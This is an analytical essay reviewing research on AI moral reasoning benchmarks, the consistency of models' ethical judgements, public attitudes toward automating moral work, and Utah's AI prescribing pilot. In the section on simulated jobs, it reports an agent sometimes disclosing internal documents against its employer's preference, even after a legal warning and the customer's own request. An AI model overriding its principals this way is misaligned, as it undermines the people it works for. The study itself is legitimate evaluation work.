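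Half of the models were no worse than lay people even on the new cases, and the models still did well on the steps after spotting the facts. The result therefore doesn't show that AI in general is unable to tell what matters. The comparison was also demanding, because the researchers had picked the best of several lay answers to each case. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experiment can't show whether current ones have the same weakness.

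It is also unclear why the models did worse. The new cases differed from the published ones in three ways: the models could not have seen them in training, the loaded words were gone, and irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones. Trouble with the irrelevant details would point to a real problem with noticing what matters, while trouble with unseen cases would suggest that the models had done well on the published ones partly from memory. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing each new case with and without the irrelevant details and comparing the answers.

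The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five steps. Training in moral philosophy may help little with everyday dilemmas between friends, relatives and colleagues, which made up most of the cases. Alternatively, the judges, who were members of the public, may not have recognised expert reasoning. If so, their verdicts on the models are also less reliable, and so are the ratings of online participants in the advice-column studies. The comparison included answers from only nine philosophers, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

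### MoReBench and the reply to it

MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, tests AI models' moral reasoning against philosophers' written standards instead of readers' impressions. For each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as listing everyone affected. The criteria are weighted by importance. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second AI model judges whether the analysis meets each criterion. The strongest models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent, and Chiu and colleagues concluded that models are still limited at moral reasoning.

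Zhu and Lazar (2026) replied in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers listed everything that might matter, while the models wrote essays, which have to be selective. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and used the benchmark's own AI judge to check how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

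| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's essay | Philosophers' points covered by the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were unfair. MoReBench's instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria as breaking this rule, for instance by requiring an answer both to raise a consideration and to explain how it affected the overall reasoning. It proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the models' original essays against the reworded criteria, the average rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

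The reply weakens the original conclusion in one respect, because no philosopher had written an essay for the benchmark to score, so nobody knew whether 70 per cent was poor, normal or excellent. Zhu and Lazar say this themselves. The table also makes it hard to argue that current models are unaware of the considerations that philosophers raise.

The evidence that models reason well is much weaker. The models in the last two rows of the table are small enough to run on a laptop, yet their rubrics covered almost as many of the philosophers' points as those of the strongest models. After the rewording, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, ahead of the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. The test may instead have become too easy to distinguish good reasoning from a list of sensible headings, since many dilemmas call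 for the same points about honesty, harm and the people affected.

Two missing comparisons would help to settle this. Measuring how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher covers would show whether 89 per cent is high. Measuring how much a model's rubric for one dilemma overlaps with the philosophers' rubric for an unrelated dilemma would show how much of the score comes from generic points.

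The rise of 18.4 points has a similar problem. Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points, which could mean either that the old criteria were unfair to all of them or that the new criteria were easier to meet. A criterion that requires an answer to explain how a consideration affects its conclusion is harder to meet than one that requires only a mention, but it is closer to what people mean by weighing reasons. Moral philosophers should judge whether such a criterion is too narrow, but in this case AI models did.

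Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. Most of the extra points are general advice on how to reason, such as linking the argument to the conclusion, presenting both sides and admitting uncertainty. The models and the philosophers added similar numbers of points on consequences, duties, rights and the obligations of particular roles (1,448 and 1,330). The philosophers more often raised specific effects, such as what a choice would do to someone's career or reputation.

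The essays still matter, because a person who asks a chatbot for advice gets an essay, not a rubric. The gap between the two columns suggests that models often leave out considerations they could have listed. An adviser should leave some out, so MoReBench can't show whether a lower essay score reflects good selection or an oversight. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the benchmark's scoring can also give a model credit for naming a consideration that plays no part in its reasoning, and deny it credit for one that it uses without naming. They add that because the scoring adjusts for length, it favours short answers that reveal little of the reasoning.

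### Do the verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes?

A person with settled views on a moral question should give the same answer when the wording changes. Researchers can test this without deciding which answer is right, so the test avoids the main weakness of the ratings.

Models' moral judgements are often inconsistent. Shaw and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhu and Lazar summarise, found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. A model's answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers gave GPT-4o the trolley problem 1,000 times, asking whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5 per cent of runs and no in 30.7 per cent, and mostly avoided a clear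 answer in the rest. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, answered yes in 99.2 per cent.

An unstable answer matters more when the AI acts on it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three simulated jobs where they had to act or hold back:

- an agent monitoring an industrial site could stop a chemical leak, although its instructions told it to wait for legal review;
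- a support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined it because of the cost;
- an agent at a financial firm could answer a customer's question about personal data directly, or send a link to the privacy policy as its employer preferred.

The researchers wrote each case in five wordings that kept every relevant fact, and varied the stakes across five levels, for example with a larger spill or a more expensive upgrade. They ran each combination 100 times. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, rewording changed that share by more than 50 points at least once.

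The models in the same experiment were not choosing at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest, a sensible response to the harm the upgrade would do. In most cases the models' verdicts either stayed constant as the stakes rose or moved steadily in one direction.

Libert and colleagues combined four measures, each with a maximum of 1, into one score:

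score = (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^(1/4)

*S* is how little the verdict changes across wordings, *M* is how consistently it moves in one direction as the stakes rise, and *D* is how close the model comes to always or never acting. *P* comes from extra versions in which everyone involved wants the same option and the rules allow it, so there is a right answer. It is 1 if the model always picks that option and 0 if it does no better than chance. In the financial case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near the maximum on the first three but had a *P* of 0.43, which gives a score of 0.81. It always disclosed the information in the ordinary version, and sometimes still insisted on doing so after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Average scores across the three jobs ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Moonshot's Kimi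 K2.6.

*D* is the most debatable part of the score. It penalises a model that acts in half of the runs, though the researchers designed the cases so that both options were defensible, and a group of thoughtful people might also split evenly. This objection is weaker when the model is a single company's agent, because two customers in identical positions would get opposite treatment for no reason. The three cases also require an immediate choice at the end of a scripted story, whereas an agent in a real job could often ask somebody first.

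### Can a model rank moral wrongs?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic kind of consistency, called transitivity, in models queried between January and April 2026. If a model judges act A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. A model that violates transitivity can't be choosing by how wrong each act is, because no ranking of the acts would produce its choices.

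The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of moral violation, including physical harm, unfairness, disloyalty and disrespect for authority. They asked five models which act was worse in each of the 21 possible pairings. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the acts in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 choices. For each choice, they read the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so they didn't have to repeat the question.

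In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking, meaning that it favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. Only eight sets met a stricter threshold of 90 per cent. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the outcome in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but as the second least serious when the researchers reversed the order of the acts in each pair.

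Sixty per cent is far above chance. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but 21 either-or choices can be made in 2,097,152 ways, so a model choosing at random would produce a consistent ranking about once in 416 attempts. The models therefore have moral preferences of some kind. The effect of order is a more serious problem, because part of what looks like a ranking of values can depend on which option comes first.

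Some of the inconsistency may arise because Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. They did so because they could read the probabilities only from the first word of the reply, and they note that models allowed to elaborate can reach different conclusions. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. People also change their moral judgements when the order of the options changes, but an earlier study that used the same kind of descriptions found that human moral judgements were transitive.

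Averaging each model's choices over all 12 sets hid the problem. Four of the five models then appeared to share nearly the same sensible ranking, similar to most people's, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of these four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. An evaluation that reports only averages can therefore make a model look more principled than it would in any single answer to a user.

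### Moral performance and moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Nature* between moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because the model has recognised and weighed the relevant reasons. They argue that a model can have the first without the second. Libert and colleagues describe the main worry as a "facsimile problem". Models learn from vast amounts of human writing on ethics, so they may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. A competent model and a good imitation would both produce acceptable or even admirable answers, so the answers can't show which of them wrote them.

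Kilov and colleagues use arithmetic to illustrate why matching people's answers does not show good reasoning. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as believing that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be good at arithmetic. Likewise, a model that agrees with most people about a moral dilemma may have learned only what people tend to say.

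Kierans and colleagues add that sharing people's values is different from applying a principle correctly. A model may give weight to fairness, for example, and still have to determine whether fairness in a particular case means equal shares, shares according to need or shares according to contribution. These interpretations lead to different verdicts, and a questionnaire that measures how much weight a model gives to fairness doesn't show which one the model would use. Most of the benchmarks the researchers reviewed measured values, and none had everything needed to test whether a model can apply principles.

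Others think the distinction matters little in practice. Terwiesch and Meincke compare GPT-4 to the models that forecast infections during the Covid-19 pandemic, which were useful even though they had no understanding of death or suffering. In their view, if GPT-4's advice helps a reader, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it.

This reply works for advice that a person reads and can reject. It works less well for new situations, because the reasons behind an answer help to predict what the model will do next. A model that refuses to sell the upgrade because it would harm the customer should also refuse when somebody rewords the request. If it refuses because the wording resembles stories about exploited pensioners, it may answer a reworded request differently. Libert and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues tested for this difference by changing details that should not matter and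 checking whether the answer changed. Their results are evidence that several current models lack competence in at least this minimal sense.

Wasson and colleagues accept that passing such a test would not prove competence either, since a model could be consistent for reasons unrelated to morality. A single fixed ranking of values is also not always the right target. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should be able to accommodate different moral commitments. Wasson and colleagues allowed for this by testing whether each set of choices could come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, but only 13 of the 60 sets could.

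Models also have to be judged by a standard that people can meet. Human moral judgement shifts with framing too, and sympathy swayed the federal judges described earlier but not GPT-4o. Neither Libert and colleagues nor Wasson and colleagues tested people on their cases under the same conditions, so their findings show that models are unreliable, but not that models are less reliable than the people who would otherwise decide.

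### Ethical work in a job

Some people reason about ethics for a living. A clinical ethics consultant helps patients, relatives and hospital staff who disagree about treatment. A research ethics committee decides whether the risks of a proposed study are acceptable, and a compliance officer checks that a firm follows the law and its own rules.

The closest tests come from clinical ethics and use written cases. In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024) had an expert panel assess GPT-4's answers to complex medical cases to find out whether the model could help ethicists. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno responded with *Large language models in medical ethics: useful but not expert*.

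The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a comparison of five chatbots with a human ethicist. One question was whether a chatbot could act as a surrogate, the person who speaks for a patient who can no longer make decisions. Four chatbots rejected the idea immediately and the fifth changed the subject. The ethicist reasoned that a surrogate's purpose is to convey what the patient would have wanted, so a chatbot able to do this might qualify. The ethicist questioned an assumption that the chatbots had accepted, a difference that a rating of polished advice could miss. However, this is only one question, and the chatbots' answers may reflect caution that their developers trained into them.

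No published study appears to have tested AI on a complete clinical ethics consultation, a research ethics review or a compliance officer's work. Libert and colleagues' simulated jobs come closest to compliance work, because the agent has to decide how far to follow its employer's instructions. But each job contains only one scripted decision, and the researchers scored consistency without judging which choice was better.

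These jobs therefore count as tasks that remain human partly because nobody has tested AI on them. Existing results give some idea of where AI would struggle. An ethics consultant rarely receives a tidy dilemma and has to learn what the disagreement is about from the records and the people involved. Half of the models Kilov and colleagues tested did worse than lay people at a similar step. Writing up the options once the facts are clear resembles the advice-column task, where GPT-4 matched a professional. A fair test would give a model and an experienced consultant the same unedited case file, let both ask questions, and have other consultants judge the results without knowing the source.

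## Which decisions do people and institutions want kept human?

Americans largely reject AI as a replacement for clergy, childcare workers and therapists, even if it did the work better and more cheaply. They accept it far more readily for office jobs such as file clerk or biostatistician. Laws, professional standards and liability also keep some decisions with people. Regulators can relax these rules, as Utah did in October 2026 when it let an AI prescribe acne treatments.

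### Moral decisions made by machines

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies on whether people want machines to make life-and-death choices. In most of them, each participant read about a decision made by either a person or a computer and rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that person or computer to make it.

| Decision | Made by a person | Made by a machine |
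|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the last two stories, the person and the machine made the same choice with the same result, so the outcome alone can't explain the gap. People also objected to the machine when the decision turned out well.

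Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to the belief that machines lack a full mind. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 on its ability to think and plan and 1.20 on its ability to feel, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. The surgery and drone stories may have encouraged this belief, since they described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the person as having a great capacity for it. The gap was larger in the driving and parole stories, which had no such description.

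The researchers then tried three ways to reduce the aversion. It fell when the machine only gave advice and a person made the final decision, but not when the machine was made to seem more capable of feeling. Stressing the machine's expertise helped only when the description made its advantage over people especially obvious.

Later experiments suggest more specific reasons for distrust. Across four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* found that people expected an AI adviser to favour whatever produces the best overall result, and that they distrusted advisers who reason this way. In Purcell and Bonnefon's *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, people's acceptance of AI that scores moral character depended on how good they expected the scores to be. Some apparent moral objections may therefore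 be doubts about quality, which better systems could reduce.

### Occupations the public would not automate

In *Performance or Principle*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley (2025) tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections in principle. They had 2,357 US adults each rate a sample of occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it is now and then with an imagined AI that clearly outperforms people at a lower cost (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). An objection that disappears in the second case was about performance, while one that remains may be a matter of principle.

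The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30 per cent to 58 per cent. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever its benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7. They classed 12 per cent of occupations as off-limits for this reason. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists the occupations at the two extremes.

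| Most repugnant | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Moral objection scores are high for occupations that involve care, spiritual authority, legal judgement or human competition. The scores do not follow how difficult the work is. Biostatistics takes years of training, but people object to automating it almost as little as they object to automating a switchboard. This is modest evidence that ethical work will stay with people, though only because the public wants it to.

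Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to automation is about performance, but their figures show that much of it remains when AI improves. Of every 100 occupations, 70 lacked public support for automation at first, and 42 still lacked it when AI was better and cheaper. About 30 of those 42 were outside the off-limits group, so people opposed automating them without finding it strongly morally repugnant. Concern about unemployment could be one reason, since a more capable AI would make unemployment worse.

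The survey also collected only about 25 ratings per occupation, so small differences between scores mean little. It asked about whole occupations rather than the tasks within them. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia and Cerquitelli (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks. They point out that studies of whole occupations overlook how much the meaning people find in their work varies between tasks in the same job. Similarly, a therapist's clients might object to an AI therapist but be glad to have AI handle the insurance forms.

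### How much human involvement workers want

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 computer-based tasks from O*NET. Workers rated tasks from their own jobs from 1 to 5 on how much they would want an AI to do each one completely, after thinking about job loss and how much they enjoyed the task. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work.

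Workers in arts, design and media were much less willing to hand tasks to AI, and their willingness averaged above 3 for only 17.1 per cent of their tasks. Several wanted AI to take over the repetitive parts of their work and leave the creative content to them. Across all occupations, workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose loss might threaten their jobs, though both relationships were weak.

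Shao and colleagues then measured human involvement on a five-level scale:

- **H1:** the AI does the task entirely by itself.
- **H2:** the AI needs a little human input.
- **H3:** the person and the AI are equal partners.
- **H4:** the AI needs human input to succeed.
- **H5:** the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

For each task, workers chose the level of human involvement they wanted, and at least two of 52 AI experts rated what was technically feasible. The two groups agreed on 26.9 per cent of tasks. On 47.5 per cent, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

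Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The experts gave H5 to mathematicians and aerospace engineers, and rated programmers, proofreaders and travel agents mostly H1. The proofs described earlier make the rating for mathematicians look outdated, so the experts' ratings are a doubtful measure of where humans are necessary.

The workers' ratings are also an imperfect measure of what they want. The survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what AI can do. A worker who trusted AI less would give a higher number even without preferring human involvement. The interviews suggest that this matters. About 28 per cent of workers expressed negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45 per cent mentioned distrust of its accuracy or reliability, 23 per cent feared losing their jobs, and 16.3 per cent said that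 AI lacks human qualities. Fewer than 5 per cent of all participants therefore mentioned a lack of human qualities, and more than twice as many mentioned accuracy or reliability, which AI developers can improve.

### When people learn that AI wrote the reply

Comparing blind ratings with ratings made after the source is revealed can isolate a preference for people, because the wording stays the same. In the advice-column experiment described earlier, naming the sources turned a small preference for GPT-4's advice into a small preference for the human columnist's, though almost half of the choices still went to the AI.

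Such a loss of support could have two causes. Readers may treat the source as a clue to faults they can't see, such as a misunderstanding of the writer's situation. This concern should weaken as people gain confidence in AI. Or they may value advice partly because a person took the trouble to think about them, which a better model can't supply.

The second reason probably matters more in care than in advice. The participants were judging answers to a stranger's letter, so they weren't seeking attention or comfort for themselves. Somebody grieving may want another person's time as well as kind words, and could feel let down to learn that a program wrote a comforting message. Even if people rated an AI's sympathetic reply highly without knowing its source, they might not accept AI as a source of comfort.

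### A model of feasibility and risk

Employers can also keep a task with people because a mistake would do too much damage. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to include this in an exposure score. They had four open-weight language models give each of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities a technical score and a risk score. The technical score runs from 0, where AI cannot do the activity without a person, to 3, where a language model can do it alone. The risk score runs from 1, for an easily corrected typing error, through 4, for a lawsuit or a major safety incident, to 5, for a death or the loss of the business.

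A fixed table converts the two scores into an automation index between 0 and 1.

| Technical score | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gao and Huang then combine the activities in two steps:

1. A task takes the *lowest* index among its activities, because one step that needs a person keeps a person involved.
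2. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks, weighted by their importance.

Suppose a job has two tasks. The first has activities at 1.0 and 0.7, so it scores 0.7. The second has one activity at 1.0 and another at 0.3 because a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, so it scores 0.3. If the first task carries 60 per cent of the weight, the job scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Averaging the activities within each task would have given 0.77.

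Only 41 of 923 occupations scored 0.6 or more, led by data scientists (0.71), editors (0.70) and mathematicians (0.69). Fashion designers (0.67) and creative writers (0.64) also scored above 0.6, since mistakes in their work rarely injure anyone. Just over half of all occupations scored below 0.3. Oral surgeons, dishwashers and cement masons scored 0, and home health aides scored 0.02. Editors scored near the top, although they were the workers who most wanted to stay involved in Shao and colleagues' survey.

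The results are weak evidence that liability protects these jobs, because Gao and Huang chose the caps in the table themselves. They call the values provisional until someone calibrates them against insurance and legal settlement data. Dishwashing mistakes are rarely fatal, so dishwashers' zero almost certainly comes from the technical score, which is 0 for complex physical work.

The instructions for the technical score had the models assign 0 to "critical moral and legal final decisions", on the grounds that AI could not complete them independently. Like the prescribing example in the 2023 ratings, this rule may present a preference for human decisions as a technical limit.

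Gao and Huang tested looser and stricter versions of the table, and the resulting rankings of occupations had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the original. They take this as a sign of robustness. It may also mean that an employer's tolerance for legal risk has little effect on the ranking, which would undercut the paper's title.

A comparison with 31 human experts gives more direct evidence about risk. These specialists in law, ethics, personnel and management, who would have to answer for a mistake, were somewhat more cautious than the language models. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most about risk, the experts gave an average score of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51.

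### Three barriers in one score

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, argue that ordinary exposure scores mix three separate questions: how much reasoning a task needs, whether it needs physical equipment, and whether institutions allow AI to help with it. Diagnosing a faulty heating system takes judgement and can be done on a computer, while repairing it takes less judgement but requires physical work. Sentencing a defendant needs no physical work, but the law requires a person to do it. A low score alone doesn't show which barrier applies.

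Three language models rated 23,850 combinations of tasks and work activities separately on each question, from 0 to 4. A rule that treats every task with a physical element as unexposed matched GPT-4's 2023 E0 ("not exposed") labels 81.1 per cent of the time. Adding the ratings for reasoning or regulation did not improve the match. The E0 label therefore mostly identified physical work and gives little information about which thinking skills AI lacks.

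Rules were a smaller barrier than the debate about licensing might suggest. The table shows the share of US working time under each kind of barrier and the researchers' estimates of how long the barriers would take to erode.

| Barrier to AI assistance | Share of working time | Estimated time to erode |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only customers' preferences | 80.4% | 1–3 years for preferences |
| Professional standards or liability | 11.5% | 3–5 years |
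| Statute | 8.0% | 5–15 years |
| The act requires a person by definition | 0.1% | More than 20 years |

About 44.7 per cent of working time goes on purely digital tasks within AI's current reasoning ability. Excluding tasks covered by professional standards, statutes or personhood lowers this share to 40.2 per cent.

This small difference depends on the question asked. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga asked whether a rule stops a licensed professional from *using* AI, and a doctor who must sign a prescription can usually still use AI to prepare it. They call the few steps where rules restrict AI a "thin chokepoint". A licence may therefore preserve the profession while employers need fewer people in it. Gao and Huang asked about complete automation, where a required signature matters much more, so the two papers' conclusions about rules conflict less than they first appear to.

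The regulatory ratings are the least certain of the three. In 18 licensed occupations, the share of tasks at the chokepoint ranged from 11 to 44 per cent, depending on which model rated them. The erosion times are forecasts, and the Utah case shows that some rules can change faster than predicted.

### Utah's acne pilot

In most places a licensed professional has to decide on a first prescription. Utah has suspended this requirement for one company, Nolla Health, and one condition, acne. Nolla's AI assesses a patient's symptoms and prescribes from a short list of topical treatments. The patient does not see a doctor in person, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that the company announced the state's approval on 5 October.

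Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month and describes three stages of supervision:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

After the first 100 patients, the AI makes the final decision in each case and the physician does quality control. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and first prescriptions were the next step.

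The early stages can catch common errors but will probably miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the chance of at least one among the first 100 patients would be 63 per cent. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent after 100 patients and 39 per cent after 500. These figures assume that the physician notices every mistake, but experiments on supervising AI give reason to doubt that. Starting with acne creams limits the harm from any mistake the physician misses.

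The contract, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), sets out what replaced the doctor's decision. Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring the service, and its terms of use may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Patients keep their other legal remedies, except where the state has relaxed the rules. The agreement lasts 12 months from the launch, covers only the service in the company's proposal, and states that it is not an endorsement.

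This weakens the argument that a person must decide so that somebody is accountable. Utah made a company accountable for decisions that no individual makes. It is less clear whether this protects patients as well as a doctor's licence does, because a company can go bankrupt, while a doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose the right to practise.

The pilot also shows that a state can exempt a company from a legal barrier without passing a new law for each case. Utah's legislature had given the state's AI office the power to grant temporary exemptions, so Nolla needed only an agreement with the office and the licensing division. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate of 5 to 15 years for statutes may be too long wherever such a power exists. But federal law still applies, and one state's experiment with acne treatment is weak evidence of when regulators might allow the same for cancer drugs.

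### Will the resistance last?

People sometimes accept in practice what they reject in a survey. In 2018, participants in Bigman and Gray's study gave computers 2.80 out of 5 for making life-and-death driving decisions. By early 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were providing more than 450,000 paid rides a week, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. The aversion did not stop the service from growing, though passengers are a self-selected group and can enjoy the ride without approving of how the car would handle an unavoidable crash.

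Visible benefits seem to matter most in changing people's minds about AI. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research in which perceived benefits influenced acceptance more than perceived risks did. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect lower prices to weaken customers' preference for people in tutoring, therapy and financial guidance, where AI costs a small fraction of what a person charges. If they are right, therapy could test Friis and Riley's moral boundary, because people who disapprove of AI therapists in a survey may still use one when they can't afford a human.

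Moral conviction is harder to change. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, which found that the press discussed AI in moral terms at least as much as it did genetically modified food and vaccines. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In representative surveys of Americans, most opponents of AI said they would not change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial.

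This finding is compatible with Friis and Riley's because it covers only people who already oppose AI, while Friis and Riley's figures describe the whole public's view of each occupation. A committed minority can still hold back adoption, for instance by boycotting a publisher or pressing for a law. Oldemburgo de Mello, the study's first author, argues in *Speak Now Regret Later* (2026) that AI's fiercest critics are opting out of the conversations that matter most, which would reduce their influence over the rules.

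Organised professions are better able to resist automation. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note that the American Medical Association has spent decades opposing laws that would let other practitioners do more of doctors' work, so AI has mostly entered medicine as a tool for doctors. But liability can also encourage the use of AI. Company directors have a legal duty to make informed decisions, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga suggest that refusing to consult a demonstrably better AI could one day breach that duty. No court is known to have ruled this way.

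The most durable barriers to automation protect acts that only count if a person performs them, such as swearing an oath, sitting on a jury or consenting to surgery. An AI could predict what a patient would choose, but its prediction would not count as consent. These acts take up about 0.1% of working time, and even then, society decides whether they require a person. American courts, for example, already treat corporations as persons that can own property but cannot give sworn testimony.

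## Has hiring shifted towards the skills said to be safe?

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI, while experienced workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs. This roughly fits the claim that judgement and interpersonal skill resist automation, since experienced workers usually have more of both. But economists disagree about how much of the change AI has caused. The data also cover only people's age, occupation and pay, not how well they exercise judgement.

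### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the latest version follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's 2023 exposure scores and tracks employment at each age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

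Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations rose by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment rose by 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

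Earlier versions of the paper reported declines of 13 and then 16 per cent, which many articles still quote. Those figures came from a regression that adjusted for changes within each firm. On the current measure, the shortfall was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so the gap has grown more slowly than it appears from the three headline numbers.

Employers have hired fewer young workers but have not dismissed more of them. Young workers also left exposed occupations less often than before. Base pay changed about as much in exposed occupations as in others, at every age. This weakens the case that judgement has become more valuable, because firms competing for it should raise experienced workers' pay. The data could miss part of a rise, because base pay excludes bonuses and shares.

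The decline also varied with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to score each occupation for automation and augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation, and this gap shrank steadily with age. Occupations that scored higher on augmentation had slightly higher growth among workers over 40.

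### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), blame interest rates for the fall in job advertisements for the most exposed occupations in *Looking for the Ladder*. These advertisements peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, eventually by more than five percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing, compared with under 2 per cent in the least exposed occupations.

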